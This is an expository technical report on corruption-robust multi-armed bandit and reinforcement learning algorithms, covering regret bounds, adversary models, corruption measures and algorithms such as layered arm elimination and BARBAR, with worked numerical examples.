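# Corruption-robust bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms and their regret bounds

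## Bandits, regret and how a few false rewards mislead a learner

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to find out which one pays best while already putting money in. Thompson first studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, headlines and search results. Reinforcement learning extends the model to cases where a choice also changes the situation the learner faces next.

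Most of the classical theory assumes that the learner sees the rewards the environment produced. Corruption-robust algorithms are designed for settings where an adversary alters some of the feedback, and researchers study how much the learner loses as a result. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced this model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, with click fraud as the main example. A bot makes searches that trigger an advertisement but never clicks on it, which lowers the advertisement's estimated click rate, so a competitor gets the space. Fake reviews can harm a restaurant in the same way. The corruption need not be malicious, since building work next door will also lower a restaurant's ratings for a while. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) studies a similar problem, false clicks on ranked lists.

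### The stochastic bandit and its regret

In the basic version, the stochastic bandit, each arm a has a fixed reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean μ(a), and every pull gives an independent draw. The learner knows K and T but none of the means, and it sees only the reward of the arm it played. It therefore has to both explore (try arms to learn about them) and exploit (play the arm that looks best so far). Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, treat this double role of each decision as central to the whole subject, because a learner gets no information about options it does not try.

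Write μ* for the highest mean. The gap of an arm is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), the reward lost on average each time the learner plays a instead of the best arm. Regret adds up these losses:

R(T) = T·μ* − Σ_t μ(a_t) = Σ_a Δ(a)·n_T(a),

where a_t is the arm played in round t and n_T(a) counts the plays of arm a. To bound the regret, then, it is enough to bound how often the learner plays each bad arm.

Papers use "regret" in different senses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, reserve the word for the difference between what the best single arm would have earned and what the learner actually earned on the same draws. Luck alone can make that difference as large as order √T. Their "pseudo-regret" compares expected rewards, so it can be far smaller, of order log T. The formula above defines pseudo-regret. Slivkins (2019),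 in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, and Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, call it regret, as this report does below.

The means in the formula are those of the clean rewards, so a false reward harms the learner only by changing its later choices. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards in their main definition of regret, but their guarantee also covers the clean version, because the two differ by at most the order of the total corruption C, the summed size of the changes.

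A learner that keeps choosing one bad arm has regret Δ·T, which grows linearly with T. A useful algorithm's regret must grow more slowly, and two benchmarks describe how slowly it can grow when no rewards are corrupted.

The first depends on the gaps and is of order Σ log T / Δ(a), summed over the suboptimal arms. Small gaps make this sum large because nearly equal arms take a long time to tell apart. If the means stay away from 0 and 1, no algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem can improve on this regret by more than a constant factor. Lai and Robbins proved the underlying lower bound in 1985.

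The second benchmark, √(KT), holds whatever the gaps are. To see why no learner can beat it, suppose every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + √(K/T). Some arm gets at most T/K pulls, which is too few to detect a difference of √(K/T). If that arm is the good one, the learner loses about √(K/T) per round for T rounds, or √(KT) in total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make this precise with a constant of 1/20.

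The first benchmark nearly implies the second. Arms with a gap below some threshold ε add at most εT regret in total, and each of the other arms adds at most about log T / ε. Choosing ε to balance the two totals gives √(KT log T), which matches the second benchmark up to a logarithmic factor.

### Arm elimination and upper confidence bounds

A learner could try every arm equally often for a while and then commit to the one with the highest average reward. Slivkins shows that, with the best choice of trial length, this gives regret of order T^(2/3), much worse than either benchmark. The weakness is that the learner explores the same amount whatever rewards it sees. Better algorithms adjust their exploration to the results, so they need a measure of how far to trust an average.

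The confidence radius is such a measure. After n pulls of an arm, put a margin of r = √(ln T / n) around its average reward. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their means, gives a probability of at most 2/T² that the true mean lies outside the margin. (Slivkins uses a radius wider by a factor of √2, which changes only constants.)

Arm elimination, also called active arm elimination or successive elimination, then works as follows:

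1. Play each surviving arm once, in turn.
2. Update every survivor's average and radius.
3. Drop an arm for good if its average falls short of another survivor's average by more than their two radii together.
4. Repeat until the rounds run out.

If all the margins are valid, the algorithm never eliminates the best arm. It keeps a bad arm a only while that arm's interval overlaps the best arm's, so Δ(a) is at most a constant times √(log T / n). This means n is at most of order log T / Δ(a)². Each pull adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the arm contributes at most order log T / Δ(a) in total, as in the first benchmark.

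UCB (upper confidence bound) never drops an arm. In each round it plays the arm with the largest sum of average reward and confidence radius. That sum is high when the arm has given high rewards or has rarely been tried, and both are good reasons to play it. This principle, called "optimism in the face of uncertainty", yields the same guarantees up to constants, and much of reinforcement learning theory builds on it.

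Both algorithms keep regret low by using little data to identify bad arms. Over a million rounds, they pull an arm with a large gap a few hundred times, then rarely or never again.

### A worked example

Suppose two arms pay either 0 or 1, with means 0.6 and 0.5, and T is one million, so ln T is about 13.8. The learner runs arm elimination with the radius √(ln T / n).

Without interference, the averages differ by about 0.1. The learner eliminates the worse arm once 0.1 > 2√(13.8/n), which happens after roughly 5,500 pulls of each arm, so the regret is about 5,500 × 0.1 = 550.

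Now suppose an adversary sets every reward of the better arm to 0. That arm's average is then 0, while the other arm's average is about 0.5. The condition becomes 0.5 > 2√(13.8/n), or n > 16 × 13.8 ≈ 221, so the algorithm discards the better arm at about the 222nd pull. The adversary changes only the rewards that would have been 1, which are about 60 percent of the better arm's rewards, so the total corruption is about 0.6 × 222 ≈ 133.

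After that, the adversary doesn't need to change any more rewards. The algorithm never plays the better arm again, so no uncorrupted reward can correct that arm's average. It plays the worse arm in 999,778 of the million rounds, losing 0.1 each time, for a total regret of 99,978. Changing about one reward in 7,500 has multiplied the regret by roughly 180.

The exact figures vary with the random rewards. The worse arm's average after 222 pulls has a standard deviation of about 0.034, and a fluctuation of that size moves the elimination to somewhere between 190 and 260 pulls. A more cautious radius doesn't help much. Slivkins's wider radius doubles both the number of pulls and the corruption the adversary needs, which rises to about 265 units. A longer game is worse for the learner because the corruption needed grows with ln T while the regret grows with T. At a billion rounds, the adversary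 needs about 200 units of corruption, and the regret is near 100 million.

With the same radius, UCB fares worse, even though it never discards an arm. After 56 zeros, the better arm's upper bound is √(13.8/56) ≈ 0.497. The other arm's upper bound stays above its true mean of 0.5, barring a very unlikely fluctuation, so UCB does not return to the better arm within the million rounds. The total corruption in this case is about 34.

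In both cases, the radius covers only the random error of an average of n uncorrupted draws, but it shrinks as n grows even if some draws were corrupted. Lykouris and colleagues point out more generally that corrupting the first O(log T) steps is enough to eliminate the optimal arm. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) reports that an adversary can force UCB-type methods into regret linear in T once total corruption exceeds the same logarithmic order.

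### The other extreme, and the aim in between

An older model, the adversarial bandit, lets an opponent set every reward in every round. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the single arm that did best on the resulting sequence. If the learner doesn't randomize, an opponent who can predict each choice can force a regret of at least T/2. The standard algorithm, Exp3, therefore draws its arm from a probability distribution. It divides the observed loss (1 minus the reward) by the probability with which it had picked that arm, and records zero for all the other arms, which makes the estimate correct on average for every arm. It then gives each arm a probability proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss), where η is a small step size. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that its pseudo-regret is at most √(2TK ln K).

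Exp3 has a much weaker guarantee than elimination when the data is honest. With two arms and a million rounds, its regret bound is about 1,670, compared with about 550 for elimination in the clean example. At a billion rounds, the figures are about 53,000 and 830. A platform with mostly genuine users and a few bots would accept this much larger bound only to guard against an adversary it doesn't face, one who controls every reward.

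Research on corruption looks for algorithms between these extremes, with regret that stays close to the clean benchmarks when C is zero and grows slowly as C increases, preferably without the learner knowing C in advance. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the standard target is now an additive bound, which is the clean regret plus a term proportional to C. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, still describe the goal as regret that "degrades gracefully with C". Under an additive bound, the 133 units of corruption in the example should add a modest multiple of 133 to the regret, whereas elimination lost almost 100,000.

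### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, the learner's actions affect what it faces next. In the episodic form, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At step h it observes a state x_h, takes an action a_h, receives a reward r_h and moves to the next state x_{h+1}. The distributions of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, and possibly on h.

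A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each step and state. Its value V^π_h(x) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state x. The Q-function Q^π_h(x, a) is the same quantity when the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The best policy's Q-function, Q*, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*_h(x, a) = E[ r_h + max_a′ Q*_{h+1}(x_{h+1}, a′) | x_h = x, a_h = a ].

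In words, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the worth of the best continuation. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator B_h, which turns any estimate f of next-step values into an estimate for the current step:

(B_h f)(x, a) = E[ r_h + max_a′ f(x_{h+1}, a′) | x_h = x, a_h = a ].

No reward follows step H, so a planner who knows the operator B can compute Q* by starting from zero after that step and applying B backwards, one step at a time. A learner has to estimate B from data. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also defines a version of B for a fixed policy, which replaces the maximum over actions with the policy's own action.

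Regret is now the sum over episodes of V*_1(x_1) − V^{π_t}_1(x_1), where V* is the best policy's value and π_t is the policy played in episode t. With a single state and H = 1, this equals the bandit regret.

In reinforcement learning, the adversary can falsify transitions as well as rewards, for example by hacking a navigation system so that it reports the wrong position. Both kinds of tampering change the Bellman operator, so Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, measure corruption by the size of that change. The weakness from the two-arm example also carries over. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* that standard algorithms explore in the early episodes, and that corruption concentrated there does them "irrevocable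 damage".

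## What the adversary sees, changes and spends

In the two-arm example, the adversary didn't need to watch the learner. Arm elimination plays the surviving arms in a fixed order, so anyone who knows the algorithm can work out in advance which rounds to corrupt. If the learner draws its arm at random, it matters a great deal whether the adversary acts before or after the draw. Papers on corruption differ on this timing, what the adversary may change, how to add up the changes, and whether the learner knows the total, so two regret bounds that look alike can apply to quite different adversaries.

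### Before or after the draw

An oblivious adversary chooses its changes for all T rounds before the first round. It may know the algorithm, but it can't react to what the learner does.

A weak adversary can react to earlier rounds. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a clean reward for every arm.
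3. The adversary, which knows the probabilities, the clean rewards and the whole history, sets a corrupted reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws its arm and sees that arm's corrupted reward.

A strong adversary acts last in each round. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the learner pulls an arm, the environment draws its reward, and the adversary sees both before choosing what reward to show the learner.

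The names vary from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues call the oblivious adversary "weak" and the weak adversary "medium". *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) uses "oblivious" for an adversary that sees the learner's probabilities but not the arm it chooses, and "targeted" for one that also sees the arm.

An episode in an MDP has many steps, so it also matters when the adversary chooses its corruption. In most work before *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the adversary picks the rewards or transitions for a whole episode before it starts. That paper points out that a learner can still outwit such an adversary by randomizing within the episode. The paper's adversary instead sees the state, action, reward and next state at every step before deciding whether to replace the reward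 and next state.

### Why randomizing helps only against a weak adversary

If the learner faces the same two arms, with means 0.6 and 0.5, and tries the better arm with probability 1/100 in each of 10,000 rounds, it sees about 100 of that arm's rewards. To lower their average to 0.4, below the other arm's mean, the adversary has to turn a third of the 1s into 0s.

A strong adversary waits for the 100 pulls, about 60 of which pay 1, and changes 20 of those 1s. A weak adversary doesn't know which rounds the learner will look at, so it has to change a third of the better arm's 1s across all 10,000 rounds. That takes about 2,000 changes, of which the learner sees only about 20. Randomizing therefore multiplies the number of changes the weak adversary needs by 100, but doesn't affect the number the strong adversary needs.

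If the learner plays the better arm in exactly every hundredth round, the weak adversary can predict those rounds, so 20 changes are enough for it too.

Wang and colleagues describe a more drastic version, in which the adversary lowers the best arm's reward every time the learner pulls it. Against some algorithms, a strong adversary can do this with total corruption of order log T, because the learner soon pulls that arm only rarely. A weak adversary would have to alter the arm's reward in all T rounds.

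### Two views of one distinction

Write c_t(a) for the change the adversary plans for action a in round t. The two standard totals are

C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)| and C_inf = Σ_t max_a |c_t(a)|.

C counts only the changes to the rewards of actions the learner played, while C_inf counts the largest planned change in each round, whether or not the learner ever saw it. For the weak adversary in the example, C is about 20 and C_inf about 2,000. (Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues write C for the quantity called C_inf here.)

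*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker et al., 2024) shows that choosing between these totals is the same as choosing between the two adversaries. A strong adversary follows a rule that sets the reward change for each action, given the history. It could write this rule down before the learner draws an action, as a table with one entry per action. Only the entry c_t(a_t) for the drawn action a_t takes effect, so changing the reward after seeing the action is equivalent to committing to a table beforehand and measuring corruption by C. Conversely, a strong adversary can reproduce any table by waiting for the action and applying its entry.

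A weak adversary must choose the size of its change without knowing the action, so its limit has to cover every entry in the table. Its total is C_inf. Guarantees are therefore bounds in terms of C for strong adversaries and C_inf for weak ones. Since C is never larger than C_inf, a bound in C is stronger than the same formula in C_inf.

The equivalence also explains why deterministic learners gain nothing from facing a weak adversary. The adversary can predict a_t and set every other entry to zero, which makes C_inf equal to C. Liu and colleagues use this to show that no deterministic algorithm for linear bandits, where each action's mean reward is linear in a known feature vector, can achieve the best possible regret against weak corruption.

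### Sums, root mean squares and maxima

Some papers replace the plain sum with T times the root mean square of the changes, or with T times the largest change. Both totals are larger than the plain sum when the adversary concentrates its changes in some of the rounds. For the weak adversary in the example, with T = 10,000 and changes of size 1, the table gives all five measures that Liu and colleagues compare. The names C_sq, C_sq,inf and C_ms are theirs.

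| Measure | Definition | Random pulls | Every 100th round |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Σ_t \|c_t(a_t)\| | 20 | 20 |
| C_sq | √(T Σ_t c_t(a_t)²) | 447 | 447 |
| C_inf | Σ_t max_a \|c_t(a)\| | 2,000 | 20 |
| C_sq,inf | √(T Σ_t max_a c_t(a)²) | 4,472 | 447 |
| C_ms | T max_{t,a} \|c_t(a)\| | 10,000 | 10,000 |

C is always the smallest and C_ms the largest. C_sq,inf is at least as large as both C_sq and C_inf, but either of those two can be larger than the other, as the last two columns show. C_inf grows when the adversary plans changes for actions the learner doesn't play, and C_sq grows when the adversary concentrates its changes in a few rounds.

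The "ms" stands for misspecification, meaning the learner's model is slightly wrong everywhere. If the learner assumes that mean rewards are linear in the features, but the true means are off by up to ζ, its data look just like data from a truly linear problem in which an adversary shifts each reward by up to ζ. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats misspecification as corruption with C = Tζ. An error of 0.001 in each of a million rounds counts as 1,000 units of corruption. All five measures agree if the error has the same size for every action and in every round. They differ when the errors are uneven, because T times the maximum counts every round as if it had the largest error.

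Errors confined to bad actions can add little to the regret. Liu and colleagues study models whose error at each action is at most ρ times that action's gap, so the total corruption C is at most ρ times the regret R. If an algorithm guarantees regret of at most A + B·C, then roughly R ≤ A + BρR. When ρ is small enough (they require at most 1/2 and at most 1/(4B)), the regret stays within a constant multiple of A, apart from a term of order √T for random noise. The argument depends on C counting errors only at the actions played, because C_inf would count the error at the worst action in every round, however rarely the learner chose it.

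### Transitions and the Bellman operator

In an MDP, false rewards and false transitions both change the Bellman operator, so the size of that change puts the two on one scale. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it for each episode. Take any guess V of how much each next state is worth, with values between 0 and 1, and let (BV)(x, a) = E[r + V(x′)]. Let B_t be the same operator under the corrupted MDP of episode t. The corruption in that episode is

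c_t = H · max |(BV)(x, a) − (B_tV)(x, a)|,

where the maximum runs over all states, actions and guesses V. They scale rewards so that an episode pays at most 1 in total.

Lowering a mean reward by 0.01 changes BV by 0.01, and diverting the learner to another state with probability 0.01 changes it by at most 0.01. The factor H allows for the same error at all H steps, so no policy's value in the episode changes by more than c_t. With a single state and H = 1, c_t is the largest change to any arm's mean, and the sum of c_t over t is a version of C_inf that counts changes in means.

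In their 2019 paper on episodic reinforcement learning, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues counted corrupted episodes. This measure is cruder because it counts an episode with one small change the same as one in which every reward and transition is false.

### Epsilon-contamination

Robust statistics limits an adversary by capping the fraction of samples it can change, but not the size of each change. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies this limit to a logged dataset of N tuples, each containing a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The adversary inspects the clean dataset and can replace up to εN tuples with any others.

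Later papers differ in what they define as a sample and which parts of it the adversary can change. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the adversary may replace the reward and next state but not the state and action. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), a sample is a pair of trajectories with a label showing which one a person preferred, and the adversary may alter the trajectories, the label or both. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) again limits the sum of the changes, so the adversary may alter every sample as long as the total stays small.

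For bandits, contamination is often random. Each reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from another source. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) models this as a mixture distribution. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) distinguishes three adversaries. The oblivious adversary picks false values without looking at the data, and the prescient adversary may use all of the data, including future rewards. The malicious adversary can also choose which rewards to contaminate based on their true values, for instance by contaminating mostly high rewards.

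The original form of the model assumes that all the data exist before the adversary acts, so it doesn't specify what the learner and the adversary each know during online learning. The online version in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* gives the adversary the advantage in information. The adversary interacts with the learner step by step, as described above, and in up to εT episodes it can replace a reward with any real number and the next state with any state.

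A cap on the fraction of corrupted rounds is in one respect looser than a cap on the sum, because it allows a single reward of minus one billion, which would exceed any reasonable C. In practice, a learner that knows the range of honest rewards can easily remove this difference by clipping any reward outside that range, as Wei and colleagues note. If clean and corrupted rewards both lie between 0 and 1, corrupting εT rounds gives a total corruption C of at most εT.

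The more serious difference is that, if ε stays fixed, the budget C grows in proportion to T, so an additive bound allows regret linear in T. Zhang and colleagues therefore seek a policy whose value falls short of the best by at most some function of ε, rather than sublinear regret.

### Whether the learner knows the budget

An algorithm that takes C as input can add C/n to an arm's confidence radius after n pulls, because corruption can have moved the arm's average by at most that much. A corruption-agnostic algorithm runs without C, but its regret bound still depends on C, the corruption that occurred. For an adaptive adversary, C_inf is itself random, and the guarantees of Gupta and colleagues hold for whatever value it takes.

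Not knowing the amount of corruption increases regret slightly against a weak adversary but much more against a strong one. Liu and colleagues point to a general method from Wei and colleagues for converting an algorithm that needs to know C_inf into one that doesn't, with an extra factor of log T in the regret bound. No such conversion exists for C, because earlier work ruled out bounds of the form √T plus a multiple of C that hold for every unknown C. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner using logged data generally needs to know ε if the dataset lacks coverage, meaning that it doesn't sample all the relevant states and actions well.

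### Clean and corrupted scores

Some papers measure regret on the clean rewards and others on the corrupted ones, and Ito describes when each is appropriate. If an adversary corrupts only what the learner observes, regret should be measured on the clean rewards. If it corrupts the options themselves, such as the forecasts of an expert the learner relies on, the learner actually receives the corrupted rewards, so measuring regret on them makes sense. Click fraud is an example of the first case, because a platform wants to serve its real users well.

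The two scores differ by at most 2·C_inf, because in each round corruption changes the rewards of the benchmark arm and the played arm by at most max_a |c_t(a)| each.

Clean regret can still be large when corruption is heavy. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. In each round, an adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. Both arms then appear to pay 1 half the time, so no learner can tell them apart. Over a million rounds, C_inf is about 500,000, and a learner that picks evenly between the arms has a clean regret of 500,000. On the corrupted rewards, Exp3's regret bound of about 1,670 still holds, because neither arm is better on average after the swaps. Compared with always picking the arm that truly pays 1, picking evenly loses about 250,000 in the honest rounds and gains about 250,000 in the swapped ones, and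 these cancel in the corrupted regret.

The adversary can force clean regret of order C_inf at any budget up to T/2 by starting with such a stretch of swaps and then stopping. So a worst-case bound for this model must use the corrupted score if its corruption term grows more slowly than C_inf. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, and Ito both prove such bounds, with corruption terms of order √C_inf. *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2022) also measures regret against the perturbed data.

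Ito compares two regret bounds for a learner that sees every option's payoff after each round. The earlier bound is of order L + C_inf on the clean score, where L = log K / Δ. Ito's is of order L + √(L·C_inf) on the corrupted score. With L = 100 and C_inf = 10,000, the formulas give 10,100 and 1,100, ignoring constants. Because these figures are for different scores, comparing them requires converting Ito's bound to the clean score, which can add as much as 20,000 and gives it the same order as the earlier bound. Ito's result is still stronger, because it implies the earlier bound but isn't implied by it.

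No such conversion exists when corruption is unbounded. *CRIMED* (2023) allows false rewards of any size, so it evaluates the learner on the clean rewards.

### The main models

| Model | When the adversary acts | What it changes | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly corrupted bandit | Before the draw | Rewards of all arms | C_inf | Gupta and colleagues |
| Strongly corrupted bandit | After the draw | Reward of the played arm | C | Wang and colleagues |
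| Contaminated bandit | At random times | Rewards, by any amount | Fraction ε of rewards | *CRIMED* |
| Misspecified model | Never (fixed error) | Mean rewards, by up to ζ | Tζ | He and colleagues |
| Weakly corrupted MDP | Before the episode | Rewards and transitions | Sum of Bellman changes | Wei and colleagues |
| Contaminated online MDP | After each step | Reward and next state | Fraction ε of episodes | Zhang and colleagues |
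| Contaminated dataset | After data collection | Whole tuples | Fraction ε of tuples | Zhang and colleagues |

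## Multi-armed bandits with corrupted rewards

Arm elimination lost almost 100,000 in the two-arm example because its confidence radius did not account for corruption. If the corruption budget is known, the learner can widen the radius. Otherwise, randomizing can still protect it against a weak adversary.

### Widening the confidence radius

Lykouris and colleagues run arm elimination with a radius that includes C/n, the most that corruption can have shifted an arm's average after n pulls:

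r(n) = √(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n,

where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean average of every arm stays within a distance of its mean given by the first term of r(n). The observed average of the best arm is therefore at least μ* − r(n), and that of any other arm a is at most μ(a) + r(n). Since μ(a) ≤ μ*, arm a can lead by at most 2r(n). Elimination requires a larger lead, so the best arm survives. The argument does not depend on when the adversary acts, so it also holds against a strong adversary.

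The wider radius delays the elimination of bad arms. Lykouris and colleagues show that (36 log(2KT/δ) + 6C)/Δ(a)² pulls are enough to eliminate arm a. Each pull adds Δ(a) to the regret, so corruption adds a term of order C/Δ(a) for every bad arm.

That calculation overstates the damage. The random error shrinks like 1/√n, so it takes order log T / Δ² pulls to bring it below a fraction of the gap. The corruption margin shrinks like 1/n, which takes only order C/Δ pulls. Wang and colleagues count the two separately, and multiplying by Δ(a) leaves log T / Δ(a) + C for each bad arm. The total regret is then of order

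Σ_a log T / Δ(a) + KC.

Lykouris and colleagues had remarked near the end of their paper that the gap could be removed from the corruption term. With a gap of 0.1, removing it makes the term ten times smaller.

In the two-arm example, suppose the learner knows that C is 133 and uses the radius √(13.8/n) + 133/n. At pull 222, where plain elimination discarded the better arm, the averages differ by about 0.5 but the two radii add up to 1.7. The adversary has now spent its budget, and honest rewards start to repair the better arm's average. The learner drops the worse arm once

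0.1 − 133/n > 2(√(13.8/n) + 133/n),

where the 133/n on the left is the damage still present in the better arm's average. This happens after about 12,200 pulls of each arm, so the regret is about 1,220. (Random fluctuations move the elimination by roughly 1,200 pulls either way.) The clean regret of plain elimination was 550, so the attack and the protection against it together cost 670, about five times the corruption.

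Regret depends heavily on the corruption budget the learner is given. With a budget of 133 and uncorrupted rewards, regret is still about 1,000, because the learner waits for a margin it doesn't need. With a budget of 10,000, regret on uncorrupted rewards rises to about 23,600. Too small a budget is worse, because an adversary can exceed it. If the budget is 133, an adversary needs only about 460 units of corruption to set the better arm's rewards to 0 and the worse arm's to 1 for about the first 420 pulls of each, and regret is then close to 100,000 again.

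Wang and colleagues also adapt the method to an unknown C. Their version runs in phases, each twice as long as the last, and the assumed corruption budget shrinks, eventually halving with each phase. In late phases, the learner may assume too little corruption and discard the best arm. But by then it pulls each surviving arm so often that C units of corruption can hide only a small gap between arms, so the arm that remains is nearly as good. The regret is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors, even against a strong adversary.

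The margin C/n also works for quantities other than rewards. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study a learner that must also respect unknown constraints, where C measures how far those constraints drift from a fixed value. If the learner knows C, the regret and the total violation are both of order √T + C, up to logarithms. If it doesn't know C and observes violations only for the arm it plays, the regret bound rises to √T + C√T.

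### A race between layers

A learner does not need to know a weak adversary's budget, C_inf, if it bases its decisions on a random sample of the rounds.

Lykouris and colleagues first consider a learner that expects either no corruption or a known amount C_inf. The learner runs two copies of arm elimination, each with its own averages. In each round, it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C_inf and the fast copy otherwise. The slow copy therefore receives about one unit of corruption on average, and at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units with probability at least 1 − δ. This means it needs a margin of only order log T / n instead of C/n. Whenever the slow copy eliminates an arm, the fast copy also eliminates it. Without corruption, both copies finish quickly, and the regret stays of order Σ log T / Δ(a).

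For an unknown C_inf, they use about log₂ T copies, called layers:

1. Draw layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), giving any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. Among the arms that survive in this layer, play the one with the fewest pulls there, and update only this layer's averages.
3. If layer ℓ eliminates an arm, remove the arm from all the faster layers too.
4. If the layer has no arms left, play one from the fastest layer that still has some.

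Layer ℓ receives about C_inf/2^ℓ units of corruption. Let ℓ* be the first layer for which 2^ℓ* is at least C_inf. From ℓ* onwards, every layer receives at most about one unit on average and so behaves like elimination on clean data. Each of these layers incurs regret of order log T / Δ(a) from a suboptimal arm a. There are at most log₂ T such layers, so their total regret from arm a is of order log² T / Δ(a).

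The faster layers may have discarded the best arm, and they can keep playing a until layer ℓ* eliminates it for them. Layer ℓ* needs order log T / Δ(a)² pulls of a. It rotates among up to K arms, so it needs up to K times as many turns, and it gets a turn only once in 2^ℓ* rounds, which is less than 2·C_inf. The faster layers may therefore play a for order K·C_inf·log T / Δ(a)² rounds, at a cost of Δ(a) each. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

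Σ_a [K·C_inf·log(KT/δ) + log T] / Δ(a) · log(KT/δ).

In this bound, the corruption multiplies the clean regret. Separating the two error terms, as Wang and colleagues do, can't remove the 1/Δ(a) factor, because C_inf enters through the time the learner waits for layer ℓ* and not through an error in the averages. Lykouris and colleagues sharpen the bound by counting, for each bad arm a, only changes to the rewards of a and of the best arm, so corrupting a third arm doesn't increase the regret from a.

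With δ = 0.01, a layer that receives uncorrupted rewards needs about 10,300 pulls of each of the two arms to separate them. In a million rounds, layers 1 to 5 reach that many pulls but the slower layers don't, and all the layers together play the worse arm about 67,000 times. The regret on uncorrupted data is about 6,700, twelve times that of plain elimination.

The original 133-unit attack no longer makes even layer 1 discard the better arm, because layer 1's margin of log T / n is enough to absorb it. A stronger adversary could set the better arm to 0 and the worse arm to 1 for about 700 rounds, using about 560 units of C_inf. Layer 1 then discards the better arm. Layer 2 gets only a quarter of the rounds, so it receives too little corruption to make the same mistake, and it eliminates the worse arm after about 97,000 rounds. The total regret is about 11,000, which is good but much lower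 than the theorem guarantees. Even at 133 units, the corruption term in the bound is close to a million before its hidden constant is included, while always playing the worse arm would give a regret of only 100,000.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues replaced the product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), never eliminates an arm. It works in epochs, and each epoch uses only the data of the one before:

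1. Start with an estimated gap of 1 for every arm.
2. In epoch m, plan n_i = λ / (estimated gap of arm i)² pulls of each arm i, with λ = 1024 ln((8K/δ) log₂ T). The epoch lasts N_m = Σ n_i rounds.
3. In each round, draw arm i with probability n_i/N_m.
4. At the end of the epoch, divide each arm's total observed reward by n_i to get its average.
5. Subtract 1/16 of each arm's old gap estimate from its average, and take the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best mean.
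6. Set each arm's new gap estimate to the difference between this value and the arm's average, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger. Then discard the data.

An arm that looks bad still gets a few pulls in every epoch, so a false impression can't last. These few pulls are no easier to corrupt than the many pulls of a good arm. Suppose the adversary spends C_m during the epoch. An arm that the learner plays with probability q receives about q·C_m of this corruption, spread over q·N_m pulls. Its average moves by about C_m/N_m, whatever q is. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every average is within

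2C_m/N_m + (old gap estimate)/16

of the true mean. The second part covers random error, and the constant in λ is 1024 = 4 × 16² to keep that error below a sixteenth of the gap estimate.

Corruption from earlier epochs can enter only through the old gap estimates, which carry little weight. Its effect on the new estimates falls by a factor of 8 in each epoch. The regret bound follows in a few steps:

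1. Corruption C_s in epoch s creates an error of order C_s/N_s in the gap estimates. After j further epochs, the error is of order C_s/(8^j·N_s).
2. An arm whose true gap is much larger than this error gets roughly its normal number of pulls, λ/Δ².
3. An arm with a smaller gap may get too many pulls, but the floor on the gap estimates limits them to order 4^j·N_s.
4. Such an arm therefore loses at most its gap times its pulls, which is of order C_s/(8^j·N_s) × 4^j·N_s = C_s/2^j.

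Summing over j gives order C_s, so corruption costs order C_inf per arm over all the epochs, and K·C_inf over all the arms. The normal pulls cost order λ/Δ(a) per arm in each of at most log₂ T epochs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

K·C_inf + Σ_a (log T / Δ(a)) · log((K/δ) log T).

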